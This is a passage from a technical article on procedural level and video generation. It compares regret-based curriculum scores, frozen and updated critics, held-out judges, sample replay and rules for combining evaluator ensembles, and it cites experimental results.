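Both formulas contain $V$, so errors in the agent's value estimates become errors in the approval score. If an agent always earns a level's maximum reward of 1 but its critic predicts only 0.6, MaxMC gives the level 0.4 when the true regret is 0. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes $R_{\max}$ as undiscounted, whereas $V$ discounts later rewards, so MaxMC can overestimate regret even with a perfect critic. On a level that the agent always solves in 100 steps for a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the average of $V$ is about 0.63, so MaxMC is about 0.37. A longer level would score even higher without offering anything more to learn.

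### Mastered levels in the training buffer

Rutherford and colleagues tested how well PVL and MaxMC identify levels that the agent solves only some of the time. They collected 2,500 levels of their robot-navigation task, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. They then scored each level with PVL, MaxMC and a simple measure called learnability:

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate. It is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent solves half its attempts. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but its scores varied so much that solved levels also ranked highly. The researchers suspect that the agent's poor value estimates are to blame, because the robot sees only its immediate surroundings and has trouble judging its prospects.

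They also examined which levels two established methods kept for training. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels and stores the high-scoring ones in a buffer for reuse. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels. The table shows averages over training:

| Levels | Success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
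| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Levels chosen for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the approved levels were hardly more useful than random ones, and the agent could already solve most of them.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed a method without a learned critic, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). It runs the agent on thousands of random levels, calculates $p(1-p)$ from the results and trains on the levels that score highest. To compare the methods, they tested each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then replayed the levels where it did worst, because some would have been among the worst only through bad luck. In single-robot navigation, all the methods did about equally well on average, but SFL agents did better on their worst levels.

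In the same setting, they tried a near-exact version of regret, generating only solvable levels and scoring each by the agent's failure rate. This worked about as well as SFL, which suggests that regret is a reasonable criterion and the approximations were the problem. Using failure rate without first removing impossible levels worked badly, because those levels have the highest failure rate.

### Two attempts to approximate regret better

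Cho and colleagues argue that PVL misses part of regret because it measures only errors in the value estimates. An agent may also have a wrong idea of what its actions will do. TRACED therefore trains a second network to predict the next observation, and adds its average error (ATPL) to the score:

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \text{PVL} + \alpha\,\text{ATPL}$$

Cho and colleagues also give a level credit if the estimated regret of other levels falls after the agent trains on it. They call this co-learnability and weight it by $\beta$. Co-learnability uses the same approximate regret, so it isn't an independent check. For instance, a level can earn credit because the value estimates on other levels become more accurate, even if the agent has become no better at playing them.

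On 12 maze tests, TRACED's average solve rate was 22% higher in relative terms than ACCEL's after the same number of updates, for 6% more training time. Cho and colleagues then changed the weights:

| Setting | Average solve rate |
|---|---|
| Both terms at their normal weight | 70% ± 4 |
| No prediction error ($\alpha = 0$) | 60% ± 10 |
| No co-learnability ($\beta = 0$) | 50% ± 9 |
| Prediction error weighted 100 times as heavily | 7% ± 1 |

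With five runs per setting, the differences between the first three rows are uncertain, but the result in the last row is clear. Prediction error may help as a small correction, but a curriculum that selects mostly for it performs very badly.

Mead and colleagues changed what counts as a surprise. PVL is high when the agent does better than expected, but on the hardest levels it is more likely to do worse. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), compares how an attempt turned out with the best prospects the agent had along the way. Over the next $n$ steps, these are

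$$V_n^{\max}(s_t) = \max_{0 \leq m \leq n}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^m V(s_{t+m})\right)$$

and the estimated regret is

$$\hat{G}_t^{(n)} = V_n^{\max}(s_t) - \left(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})\right)$$

Suppose the agent's expected reward rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when it picks up the key, but it then fails to open the door and receives no reward. Ignoring the discount, the estimate at the start is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. In a deterministic level with correct values, an expected reward of 0.8 means that a return of 0.8 was possible.

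MNA averages these estimates over the attempt and over different values of $n$. An overconfident agent could still give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible levels, but also solvable ones that the agent hasn't solved yet.

They tested MNA with PLR, ACCEL and their own trained generator, DEGen, which builds each part of a level only when the agent is about to see it. The table shows the share of attempts in which agents solved hand-designed test levels, averaged over eight runs. Sokoban is a puzzle game about pushing boxes into place.

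| Training method | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

MNA was the best score in both kinds of maze but did much worse than MaxMC with ACCEL in Sokoban. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may be better where more of the solvable levels are hard, since the curriculum then doesn't need to search for hard ones. SFL's advantage over random levels in the mazes almost disappears in Sokoban, where most random levels are impossible. How well these scores work evidently depends on which levels the generator tends to make.

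### A maze with nothing to learn

All these scores can favour a level whose outcome depends on luck. For example, a maze might have two identical doors. The agent opens one, the episode ends, and a coin flip decides whether the agent receives a reward of 1 or nothing. No policy can win more than half the time, so an agent that wins half the time has zero regret.

Now compare a maze where a sign shows which door has the reward. An agent that hasn't learned to read the sign also wins half the time, but it could learn to win every time. If its critic correctly expects 0.5 in both mazes, the scores are:

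| Score | Maze with a sign, before learning | Maze with a sign, after learning | Random maze, at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| PVL | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| MaxMC | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learnability | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| MNA with $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

PVL is 0.25 because half the attempts turn out 0.5 better than expected and the other half count as zero. MaxMC is 0.5 because the agent has won at least once, so $R_{\max}$ is 1. Before the agent learns to read the sign, true regret is the only score that differs between the two mazes. Afterwards, the random maze keeps its score and rises in the ranking as the agent masters other levels, so it can take up a growing share of training. TRACED can raise the random maze's score further because no network can predict a coin flip.

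PAIRED handles this maze correctly because both agents win half the time, so the average difference is zero. Rutherford and colleagues limit learnability to deterministic levels, and Mead and colleagues' derivation also assumes determinism, so neither claims to cover this case. But many simulated worlds have random outcomes or other players who are hard to predict.

A maze that is simply impossible causes less trouble. If the agent's critic wrongly predicts a return of 0.6, PVL is 0 and MaxMC is −0.6. MNA would be 0.57, but the rule for unsolved levels sets it to 0.

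Exact regret doesn't always show how much an agent can still learn either. Suppose the reward is behind the left door in one level and the right door in another, and the agent can't tell which level it is in. The best policy for each level wins every time, while an agent that chooses at random wins half the time, so its regret is 0.5 in each. More practice can't lower its regret in one level without raising it in the other. Rutherford and colleagues cite work showing that training can stagnate when regret and learnability differ.

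### When a generator trains on the score

The random maze shows that the score is inaccurate, but whether a generator has exploited the score depends on where the maze came from. PLR's generator is random and never changes, so it cannot learn to exploit the score. If PLR keeps the maze, that is an ordinary scoring error, though repeated selection makes it harmful. In the mazes with a key, agents trained using PLR with PVL solved 3% of attempts, compared with 52% for agents trained on random levels. Selecting levels by a poor score can therefore be far worse than not selecting them at all, even when the generator learns nothing.

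ACCEL is closer to exploitation because it searches for variations of levels that already score highly. In Rutherford and colleagues' experiment, its buffers contained even more solved levels than PLR's, as we would expect if the search amplified the scores' bias towards solved levels. But the difference could also come from the kinds of levels ACCEL's changes produce, or from differences between the agents.

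A generator that trains on PVL or MaxMC could learn to make random mazes in large numbers. Mead and colleagues trained DEGen on each of the three scores. With PVL or MaxMC, the resulting agents usually did worse than agents trained on random levels, and never better. With MNA, the same kind of generator gave the best results in both kinds of maze, so the difficulty of training a generator can't fully explain the poor results with PVL and MaxMC.

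This is consistent with critic exploitation, but the agents' solve rates don't prove it. PVL and MaxMC may have been poor guides from the start, without getting worse as the generator trained. To find out, researchers could save levels from several stages of training and compare each stage's scores with true regret, using small mazes where a program can find the best route.

A run with DEGen took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for PLR. The extra time helped mainly in larger mazes, where useful levels are harder to find at random. Among agents trained with MNA in 21-by-21 mazes, those using DEGen solved test mazes with a key in 80% of attempts, compared with 43% for those using PLR.

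### What exact regret would guarantee

Despite these problems, a strong reason to base a curriculum on regret is that it may reduce goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere when the mouse is deployed, a mouse that learned to go to the corner still navigates competently but goes to the wrong place.

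Suppose the best possible return is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. Always going to the corner then lowers average return by at most 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for average return can end with such a policy if it stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, and missing it lowers return by more than 0.8 each time, the policy loses more than 0.72 on average.

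A generator that maximises regret would train the mouse on those rare mazes, because going to the corner has almost no regret in the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's return will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes the agent can see the whole level. A similar result holds for partial observation, but it must allow for regret that no single policy can avoid.

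The guarantee also depends on the generator finding the levels with the highest true regret. If the generator falls slightly short, the bound gets only slightly worse, but an approximate score can miss these levels completely. Suppose the mouse has always gone to the corner, and its critic predicts a return of 0.9 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere. The true regret is close to 1. MaxMC gives the maze −0.9 because the best return so far is 0. PVL gives it 0 because the mouse never does better than the critic predicted, and MNA gives it 0 because the mouse has never solved it. PAIRED also gives it 0 if the antagonist has learned to go to the corner.

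Agents usually act partly at random during training, so the mouse may sometimes find the cheese by accident and give these scores something to detect. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, existing regret-based methods produced less goal misgeneralisation than training on random levels. The more advanced methods reduced it further but didn't eliminate it.

Even exact regret depends on the reward function. The proof assumes that rewards are correct in the rare levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, but designers may have checked the rewards least in those levels. If the reward is wrong there, an agent that does what the designers want will have high regret, and the generator will keep producing those levels until the agent learns to maximize the faulty reward.

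## Freezing the critic, updating it, or keeping one out of training

While a generator trains against a critic, the developer can freeze the critic or keep updating it. Freezing prevents joint drift and cycling but leaves all the critic's blind spots in place. Updating can remove the blind spots that the generator has found, but it also keeps changing the generator's training objective. In both cases, the developer can also keep a separate critic out of training and use it only to measure the output. This held-out critic does not remove blind spots, but it can reveal that the training score no longer tracks quality.

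### The same score every time

In the platform game, a critic that retrained on its own approvals went from accepting five-tile gaps to accepting 15-tile gaps. If the developers had frozen it at the start, the limit would have stayed at five. A frozen critic also keeps rejecting the designs it rejected at the start, so the generator gains nothing by returning to them. Because the critic doesn't change, scores from different dates are comparable, and a higher score this month than last month must come from a change in the levels.

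The levels may not have improved, though, because the generator may only have found a blind spot in the critic. The critic also becomes outdated when the game changes. If the designers add a double jump that lets the character clear eight tiles, a critic trained before the update will keep rejecting seven-tile gaps, even though the character can now clear them.

The best-known frozen critic in image generation is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. A network trained to classify ImageNet photographs turns each image into a list of features. If the real images' features have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated images' features have mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, then

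$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

and a lower value is better. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that these features are very close to the network's class predictions. They could lower FID substantially just by matching how often the network's top classes came up in the two collections, without any improvement in the images. Bow ties and seat belts are both ImageNet classes, for example. A set of generated portraits with the right share of bow ties can therefore score better although no face looks more real. A frozen critic of furnished rooms might reward the right mix of lamps and rugs in the same way.

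### Robot videos and a frozen reward model

Training against a frozen critic can still work well. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot world model, a video generator that predicts what cameras will show next from images of a scene and a sequence of robot actions. Most recordings of robots show successful attempts, so such models tend to predict success even when an action should fail. For example, the predicted video may show an object rising with a gripper that missed it.

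Because recording thousands of real failures would have been expensive, Li and colleagues took recorded movements, shifted the gripper's final position and had the model generate the resulting video. No real footage exists for these altered actions, so they needed a critic to judge the videos. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model, to predict the probability of a defect in the robot, in the objects and in the interaction between them. The team's own model and seven others generated about 88% of the 31,600 training videos, so the critic had learned from many of the mistakes such models make.

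They then froze the critic. For each action sequence, the generator produced a group of videos, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. Videos of unaltered actions also earned a reward, weighted half as much as each defect score, for matching the recorded footage pixel by pixel. The generator can't raise this part of the reward by exploiting the critic, because the footage is fixed.

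Three people then looked for defects in videos of 160 altered actions, without knowing which model had produced each one. The table compares the generator before and after training against the critic. The last row gives PSNR on recorded actions, which measures closeness to real footage (higher is closer).

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with object defects | 31.88% | 3.12% |
| Videos with interaction defects | 48.12% | 6.25% |
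| Closeness to recorded footage | 22.66 | 23.06 |

On held-out videos, the critic matched the human label only 79% of the time for object defects and 83% for interaction defects. Training against it still removed most of the defects people could see, and a combined score for video quality on recorded actions barely fell, from 72.84 to 72.51.

It is less clear what kept the generator from exploiting the critic. Li and colleagues report no run without the footage comparison, so its contribution is unknown. The comparison also never applied to the altered actions where most of the risk lay. They kept the 14-billion-parameter base generator fixed and trained about 0.7 billion parameters, mostly in added layers, which may have limited how much the output could change.

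The human check also shares a blind spot with the critic, because both rely on the same camera views. If the gripper hides an object, a video can look plausible while the object behind it behaves impossibly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system may generate or reward such videos. In another test, they compared generated videos of 240 robot attempts with a physics simulator's results. People's verdicts on whether the video showed success matched the simulator in 217 cases. This test does provide a ground-truth check, but they didn't run it on the earlier version of the generator, so it can't show what the frozen critic contributed.

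### Simulating what the surrogate likes best

A simulator can also supply the labels for updating a critic. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* introduced a method, DSAGE, that repeatedly tests a surrogate on the levels it currently rates highly. The aim is a large collection of valid levels that make a fixed agent behave in different ways. In the maze experiments, a grid sorts levels by their number of walls and the length of the agent's path. It has 41,472 cells, and each cell keeps the best level found for that combination. The method works as follows:

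1. The agent plays some random levels, and the surrogate trains on the results.
2. A search fills a temporary grid using only the surrogate's predictions. It evaluates about 1.5 million candidates in around 90 seconds. At an average of 3.5 seconds per maze, simulating them one after another would take two months.
3. The program divides the temporary grid into blocks, picks one random level from each and has the agent play it (50 times for a maze, five for a *Super Mario Bros.* level).
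4. The true results decide which levels enter the final collection. The surrogate retrains on them, the program empties the temporary grid, and the process returns to step 2.

If the surrogate overrates a level, the mistake uses up a simulation, but the level doesn't enter the final collection under a false score. The mistake also becomes a training example. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) explains that emptying the temporary grid matters because the surrogate changes in every round, so each new grid tends to supply levels for different parts of the final collection.

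The researchers scored each method by adding up the quality of its levels across all cells. A maze counted as 1 if it was solvable and 0 if not, and a Mario level counted as the fraction the agent completed. The basic version in the table simulates every level in the temporary grid, while the full version simulates only a sample and also trains the surrogate to predict where the agent will go.

| Version | Total quality, mazes | Total quality, Mario |
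|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11,740 | 1,306 |
| Basic, with longer training | 12,618 | 1,984 |
| Simulating only a sample | 14,205 | 4,067 |
| Full DSAGE | 16,447 | 4,362 |

In the mazes, an ordinary search that simulated every candidate reached 10,481, so the full version did 57% better. In Mario, DSAGE needed about 2,460 simulations to reach a total of 1,306, while the search without a surrogate needed 5,760. The basic version needed 10,000, so a surrogate can be worse than none if the program corrects it too rarely.

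Simulating only a sample helped because it allowed more rounds of correction. With the same number of simulations, the maze surrogate went through about 220 rounds instead of six or seven. More rounds also mean more training, so the researchers tested whether that explained the improvement by giving the basic version the same total training over its few rounds. The second row of the table shows that this helped a little but left most of the gap. The gains therefore came mainly from correcting errors that the search had just found.

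The surrogate's predictions remained inaccurate for the levels they were used to select. After a complete maze run, the researchers filled one more temporary grid and simulated every level in it. Only 0.06% of the levels belonged in the cell that the surrogate had predicted, and the average miss was about 54 cells. In Mario, 2% were in the right cell and the average miss was about 14. The predictions were good enough to guide the search, but a developer who used them to approve levels without simulation would have got a very different collection from the one predicted.

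### A video critic that updates without playtests

No simulator can determine whether a generated video looks good, so an updated video critic needs labels from another source. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) retrained a critic alongside Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video model. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a latent, a compressed version of the video, which a decoder then turns into frames. Decoding takes a lot of computation, so some critics score the unfinished latents directly.

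Su and colleagues call it "latent reward hacking" when such a critic's score stays high while the decoded video gets worse. They suggest that latents are especially easy to exploit because tiny changes to a latent can raise the score, no decoder separates the generator from the critic, and the gradient path from the score back to the generator is short.

Their frozen critic failed quickly. Its score reached about 0.95 within 20 generator updates. The videos started to blur around update 15, had a grid pattern by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100.

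The researchers then added an anchor by also continuing to train the generator on real videos. This slowed the damage. Across 1,000 updates, the critic's average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while the share of test videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28%. In a longer run with the anchor, the score showed no clear upward trend. They conclude that a generator trained against a frozen critic either exploits it quickly or makes little progress.

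*DreamTrue* shows that this does not always hold, but its generator had much less opportunity to exploit the critic. The critic scored decoded video, and the generator learned only which videos had scored well. CORE's generator follows the gradient through the critic, which shows how to change a latent to raise its score.

The frozen critics also show that validation accuracy can be a poor predictor of exploitation. Su and colleagues built critics on features from different layers of the video model. A critic using layer 16 picked the preferred video in 71.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 68.2% for one using layer 4. But motion collapsed sooner when the generator trained against the more accurate critic, after 290 generator updates rather than 420.

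CORE alternates between the two models. Each text prompt comes with two real videos, a preferred one $x^+$ and a less preferred one $x^-$. The critic takes ten updates while the generator stays fixed, each on a newly generated video $\hat{x}$ for a prompt. The generator then takes one update while the critic stays fixed. If $\ell(x)$ is the critic's raw score, the critic minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\ell(\hat{x})-\ell(x^+)}\right)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\right)\right]$$

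The first term trains the critic to score the generated video below the preferred real one. With this term alone, the critic would be a GAN discriminator, which only has to recognise generated videos. The second term makes it rank two real videos, so it also has to learn something about quality.

The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{generator}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat{x})\right)\right] + \lambda_k K + \lambda_f F$$

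where the first term falls to zero once the generated video scores as high as the real one for the same prompt. As with Bontrager and Togelius's generator, there is then nothing to gain from pushing the score further. $K$ pulls the generated video's features towards those of the preferred real video, $F$ is the usual loss for training on real videos, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights.

Nobody checks the generated videos during this process. The critic learns to rank them below the preferred real ones only because they were generated, so a generated video that looked better than the real one would still be labeled worse. The critic is a small network that scores features from the generator's own layers, so updating the generator can change the critic's scores even while the critic's weights stay fixed.

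Su and colleagues measured the results with VBench, an automated benchmark that played no part in the training losses. The average in this table covers six of its measures:

| Setup | Updates | Videos with motion | Image quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Frozen critic | 500 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Updated critic, fixed target score | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
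| Updated critic, fixed target score | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| CORE | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

Updating the critic was not enough. In the third and fourth rows, the generator had to reach a fixed score instead of matching a real video, and it didn't have the feature anchor $K$. It improved briefly and then produced almost nothing but still scenes. Still scenes do well on the benchmark's measures of consistency between frames, so the average understates the damage. In a related run, evaluating a running average of the generator's weights only slowed the decline.

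CORE remained stable for 600 updates, but the experiments don't show how much of that stability came from updating the critic. In shorter comparisons, replacing the fixed target with a real video's score kept motion at its original level, and the feature anchor then added 12 to 15 points. Su and colleagues think the anchor led the generator to copy camera and object movement from the real videos. They don't report results for a frozen critic with the same target and anchor, which would isolate the effect of updating.

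The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The appendix lists two runs with the same target and feature anchor, also at 600 updates, whose six measures average about 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original generator. The evidence that CORE avoids collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces better videos, and Su and colleagues don't report a human evaluation that could settle whether it does.

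### Replaying old samples

CORE's critic trains on newly generated videos in every update, so it may become worse at detecting flaws that the generator has stopped producing. The pairs of real videos stay in the data, but they contain no examples of those flaws.

Sample replay reduces this risk. The developer stores some of the generator's earlier output with its labels and mixes it into each critic update, so the critic keeps training on old exploits that the generator might return to.

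It matters which results the developer keeps for retraining. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* retrains its surrogate on the latest 20,000 results. A Mario run had about 10,000 simulations, so this included every result. In a maze run of 100,000, the oldest 80,000 results would have been dropped by the end.

Suppose 100 of the first 10,000 mazes had a rare flaw that then disappeared. By the end of the run, the latest 20,000 mazes would include none of those 100, while a random 20,000 from the whole history would include about 20. The program can maintain this random sample without storing every maze. When maze number $t$ arrives, the program adds it to the sample with probability $20{,}000/t$, replacing a randomly chosen maze already there.

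Replay works only while the old labels remain correct. The agent in DSAGE never changes, so a result from the first round is still valid in the last. In an automated curriculum, old results go out of date as the agent improves, so the developer would have to rerun the stored levels with the current agent.

Levels that don't load are an exception because their value never changes. Bontrager and Togelius's critic seemed to stop estimating that value correctly once such levels became rare, and replaying a few hundred of them would have been an easy precaution.

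Replay also can't help with flaws that nobody has labelled. If the critic wrongly approved a level and no check corrected it, replaying the level with an "accept" label reinforces the mistake. Using a larger share of each update for old samples also slows the critic's learning about new ones.

### Keeping a judge out of training

When a generator exploits its training critic, a held-out critic's score should stay flat or fall while the training score rises. This check works only if the two critics make different mistakes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report that the image generator FastGAN achieved about the same FID as the stronger StyleGAN2 when its training used a network pretrained on ImageNet, but people rated its images worse. Although FID wasn't the training loss, it also relies on ImageNet features, so it wasn't independent enough to reveal the problem.

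Two critics can also share a blind spot because they receive the same inputs, and replacing one with the other doesn't change those inputs. *3D-DefectBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models that judge generated 3D objects, notes that a person can rotate and zoom an object while the model receives only a prepared set of views.

In June 2026, researchers trying to specialise TRELLIS for furniture used one judge for training and another for evaluation. TRELLIS is an open generator that turns a single image into a 3D object. Qwen2.5-VL-7B supplied the preferences for training, and InternVL3-8B compared the resulting objects with those from the original generator. The researchers used separate judges so that a model wouldn't evaluate objects optimised for its own preferences.

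None of the six methods the researchers tried beat the original generator. The most successful one, which repaired the generator's reading of badly degraded input images, won 50% of comparisons, short of the 65% target. The training signal was part of the problem. When the judge compared two objects from the original generator, swapping their order reversed its preference 94% of the time, so its choice depended almost entirely on position. To get any usable preferences, the researchers had to create pairs with an obvious difference in quality.

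A null result like this doesn't show that the generator exploited the training judge, because that would require the training judge's score to rise while the evaluation judge's stayed flat. The test also used only eight objects, and the researchers treat the win rates as indicative. If each object gave one verdict, a method would need to win on six of the eight to reach 65%. A method that truly won 65% of the time would fall short in about 57% of such tests. The held-out evaluation judge gave the researchers a reason not to claim an improvement, but the test could easily have missed a real one.

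In *WorldReward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to compare two videos from a world model that lets the user steer the camera. The critic, also called WorldReward, judges which video follows the camera commands better and which has better visual quality. They then used these preferences to train HY-WorldPlay 1.5, an existing world model, and measured its output with two models that hadn't supplied the reward. DepthAnything3 estimated the camera's path, and HPSv3 scored the look of individual frames.

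They compared the result with WorldCompass, an earlier version of the same world model trained on a geometric reward and HPSv3 scores. For long videos with combined movements, the results were:

| Generator | Commands followed | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay 1.5 | 19.7% | −0.33 |
| WorldCompass | 54.8% | 0.73 |
| Trained with WorldReward | 56.4% | 1.02 |

The new generator scored higher on HPSv3 than the one that had trained on it, which would be unlikely if the new generator had only learned WorldReward's quirks. Two automated measures could still share a mistake, so Wang and colleagues also had people compare 200 pairs of videos. The next table gives the share of verdicts for the new generator, then the share for WorldCompass, and the rest were ties.

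| Judge | Following commands | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| WorldReward | 43.5% to 38.6% | 55.9% to 27.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5% to 39.4% | 50.6% to 29.8% |
| People | 39.8% to 34.8% | 48.9% to 25.2% |

All three preferred the new generator. For visual quality, WorldReward's margin was 28.6 percentage points and the human margin was 23.7, so the training critic may have slightly overrated the generator it had trained. For following commands, the margins were almost identical.

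The human verdicts are better evidence than WorldReward's agreement with GPT-5.5, because the two models are not fully independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original training labels for WorldReward, and GPT-5.5 then audited them and revised 42% of the annotations. If GPT-5.5 has a consistent bias, WorldReward may have learned it, and their agreement would prove little.

GPT-5.5 can still serve as a rough control, because no generator had trained against it. On a benchmark of videos from a range of generators, WorldReward matched the human majority on command-following 77.6% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 74.2% of the time. On the 200 pairs, which included videos from the generator WorldReward had trained, they matched individual human verdicts 70.3% and 69.1% of the time. Since both fell, most of WorldReward's drop probably comes from closer comparisons and from using individual verdicts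 instead of majorities. WorldReward fell about two points more than GPT-5.5, which could be a sign of exploitation, but the difference is too small to mean much.

### When the held-out critic chooses the checkpoint

Developers save many versions of a generator during training, called checkpoints, and the held-out critic is the obvious way to choose among them. The uses of vision-language judges listed in *3D-DefectBench* include comparing checkpoints repeatedly and labelling training data for other evaluators. Both uses let a held-out critic's errors affect training, even though the generator never receives the critic's score.

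Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and the held-out critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of one point. As with selecting the best of a batch of ten, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. If the developers report that score as the final result, they will overstate the generator's quality.

One such choice does limited harm, but developers rarely stop there. They train ten variants from the winning checkpoint, pick the best, and repeat. This is an evolutionary search with the held-out critic as its fitness function, though it is much slower than ordinary training. If quality and error vary equally and independently among the variants, each round adds about 1.09 standard deviations of each. After 20 rounds of independent changes, the generator has improved by about 22 standard deviations, and the critic overrates it by the same amount. If the critic's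 errors have heavier tails than quality does, most of the apparent improvement could be error.

The same thing happens when developers use the held-out score to set the learning rate, weight several rewards or decide when to stop. One choice among ten options conveys at most 3.3 bits about the critic ($\log_2 10$), far less than thousands of gradient updates could. But the information accumulates with each choice, and most teams don't count how many they make.

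The CORE experiments show how a checkpoint choice can hide a failure. The run with an updated critic and a fixed target averaged 83.6 on VBench after 300 updates and 73.4 after 750. A team that kept the checkpoint with the best average would have chosen the earlier one, and could have reported a gain of more than two points over the original generator without mentioning the later collapse. Image quality had already fallen by about four points at 300 updates, so selecting on the average would have favored motion despite that known loss.

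As a precaution, a team can use one held-out critic to choose checkpoints and keep another that nobody consults until the choice is final. The final critic should differ in its training data and inputs as well as its architecture, and a simulator or fresh human labels would be better still. If the team changes the generator after seeing the final score, that critic has started to influence training, and the next version needs a new one.

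## Evaluator ensembles

A developer can also combine the verdicts of several evaluators, so that one critic's mistake isn't enough to get a bad level approved. The members of this ensemble may all estimate the same quality, like three networks that each predict whether a level is playable, or they may check different qualities, with one critic for playability and another for appearance. The protection depends on the rule that combines the scores and on how often the members make the same mistakes.

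### Rules for combining scores

Suppose $k$ critics give a level the scores $S_1, \dots, S_k$. The simplest rule takes their mean:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S_i$$

Averaging reduces errors that differ between critics, but a single critic that hugely overrates a level can still pull the mean up. The minimum, $\min_i S_i$, prevents this because the harshest critic sets the score. Another option is to subtract a multiple of the spread, so that a level loses points when the critics disagree about it:

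$$\bar{S} - \lambda s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(S_i - \bar{S})^2}$$

A unanimity rule approves a level only if every critic's score reaches that critic's pass mark, $S_i \geq t_i$. It is the yes-or-no version of taking the minimum score.

The next table applies the three scoring rules to invented scores from five critics, with $\lambda = 1$:

| Level | Scores | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
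|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Broken | 3, 3, 3, 3, 28 | 3 | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| Good but unusual | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 9 | 7.4 | 1 | 4.2 |

The mean ranks the broken level first. The minimum fixes that but ranks the unusual level last even though it is the best, perhaps because one critic's training data had no similar example. Subtracting the spread puts the broken level last but still ranks the ordinary level above the unusual one. The median would rank all three correctly, but only because at most one critic is badly wrong about each level.

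The cautious rules therefore tend to reject original content, since critics are more likely to disagree about it. If the combined score also trains the generator, the generator learns to avoid such content. The minimum also ranks ordinary levels less accurately than the mean does, because it uses only one critic's score. With five critics whose errors are independent and standard normal, the error of the minimum has a standard deviation of about 0.67, compared with 0.45 for the mean.

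For approval decisions, suppose each of three critics approves 5% of bad levels and rejects 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Bad levels approved | Good levels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One critic decides | 5% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.0125% | 27.1% |

With five critics, requiring unanimous approval would reject 41% of good levels. A developer who can easily generate new levels may accept that, but a majority rule is better when good levels are scarce.

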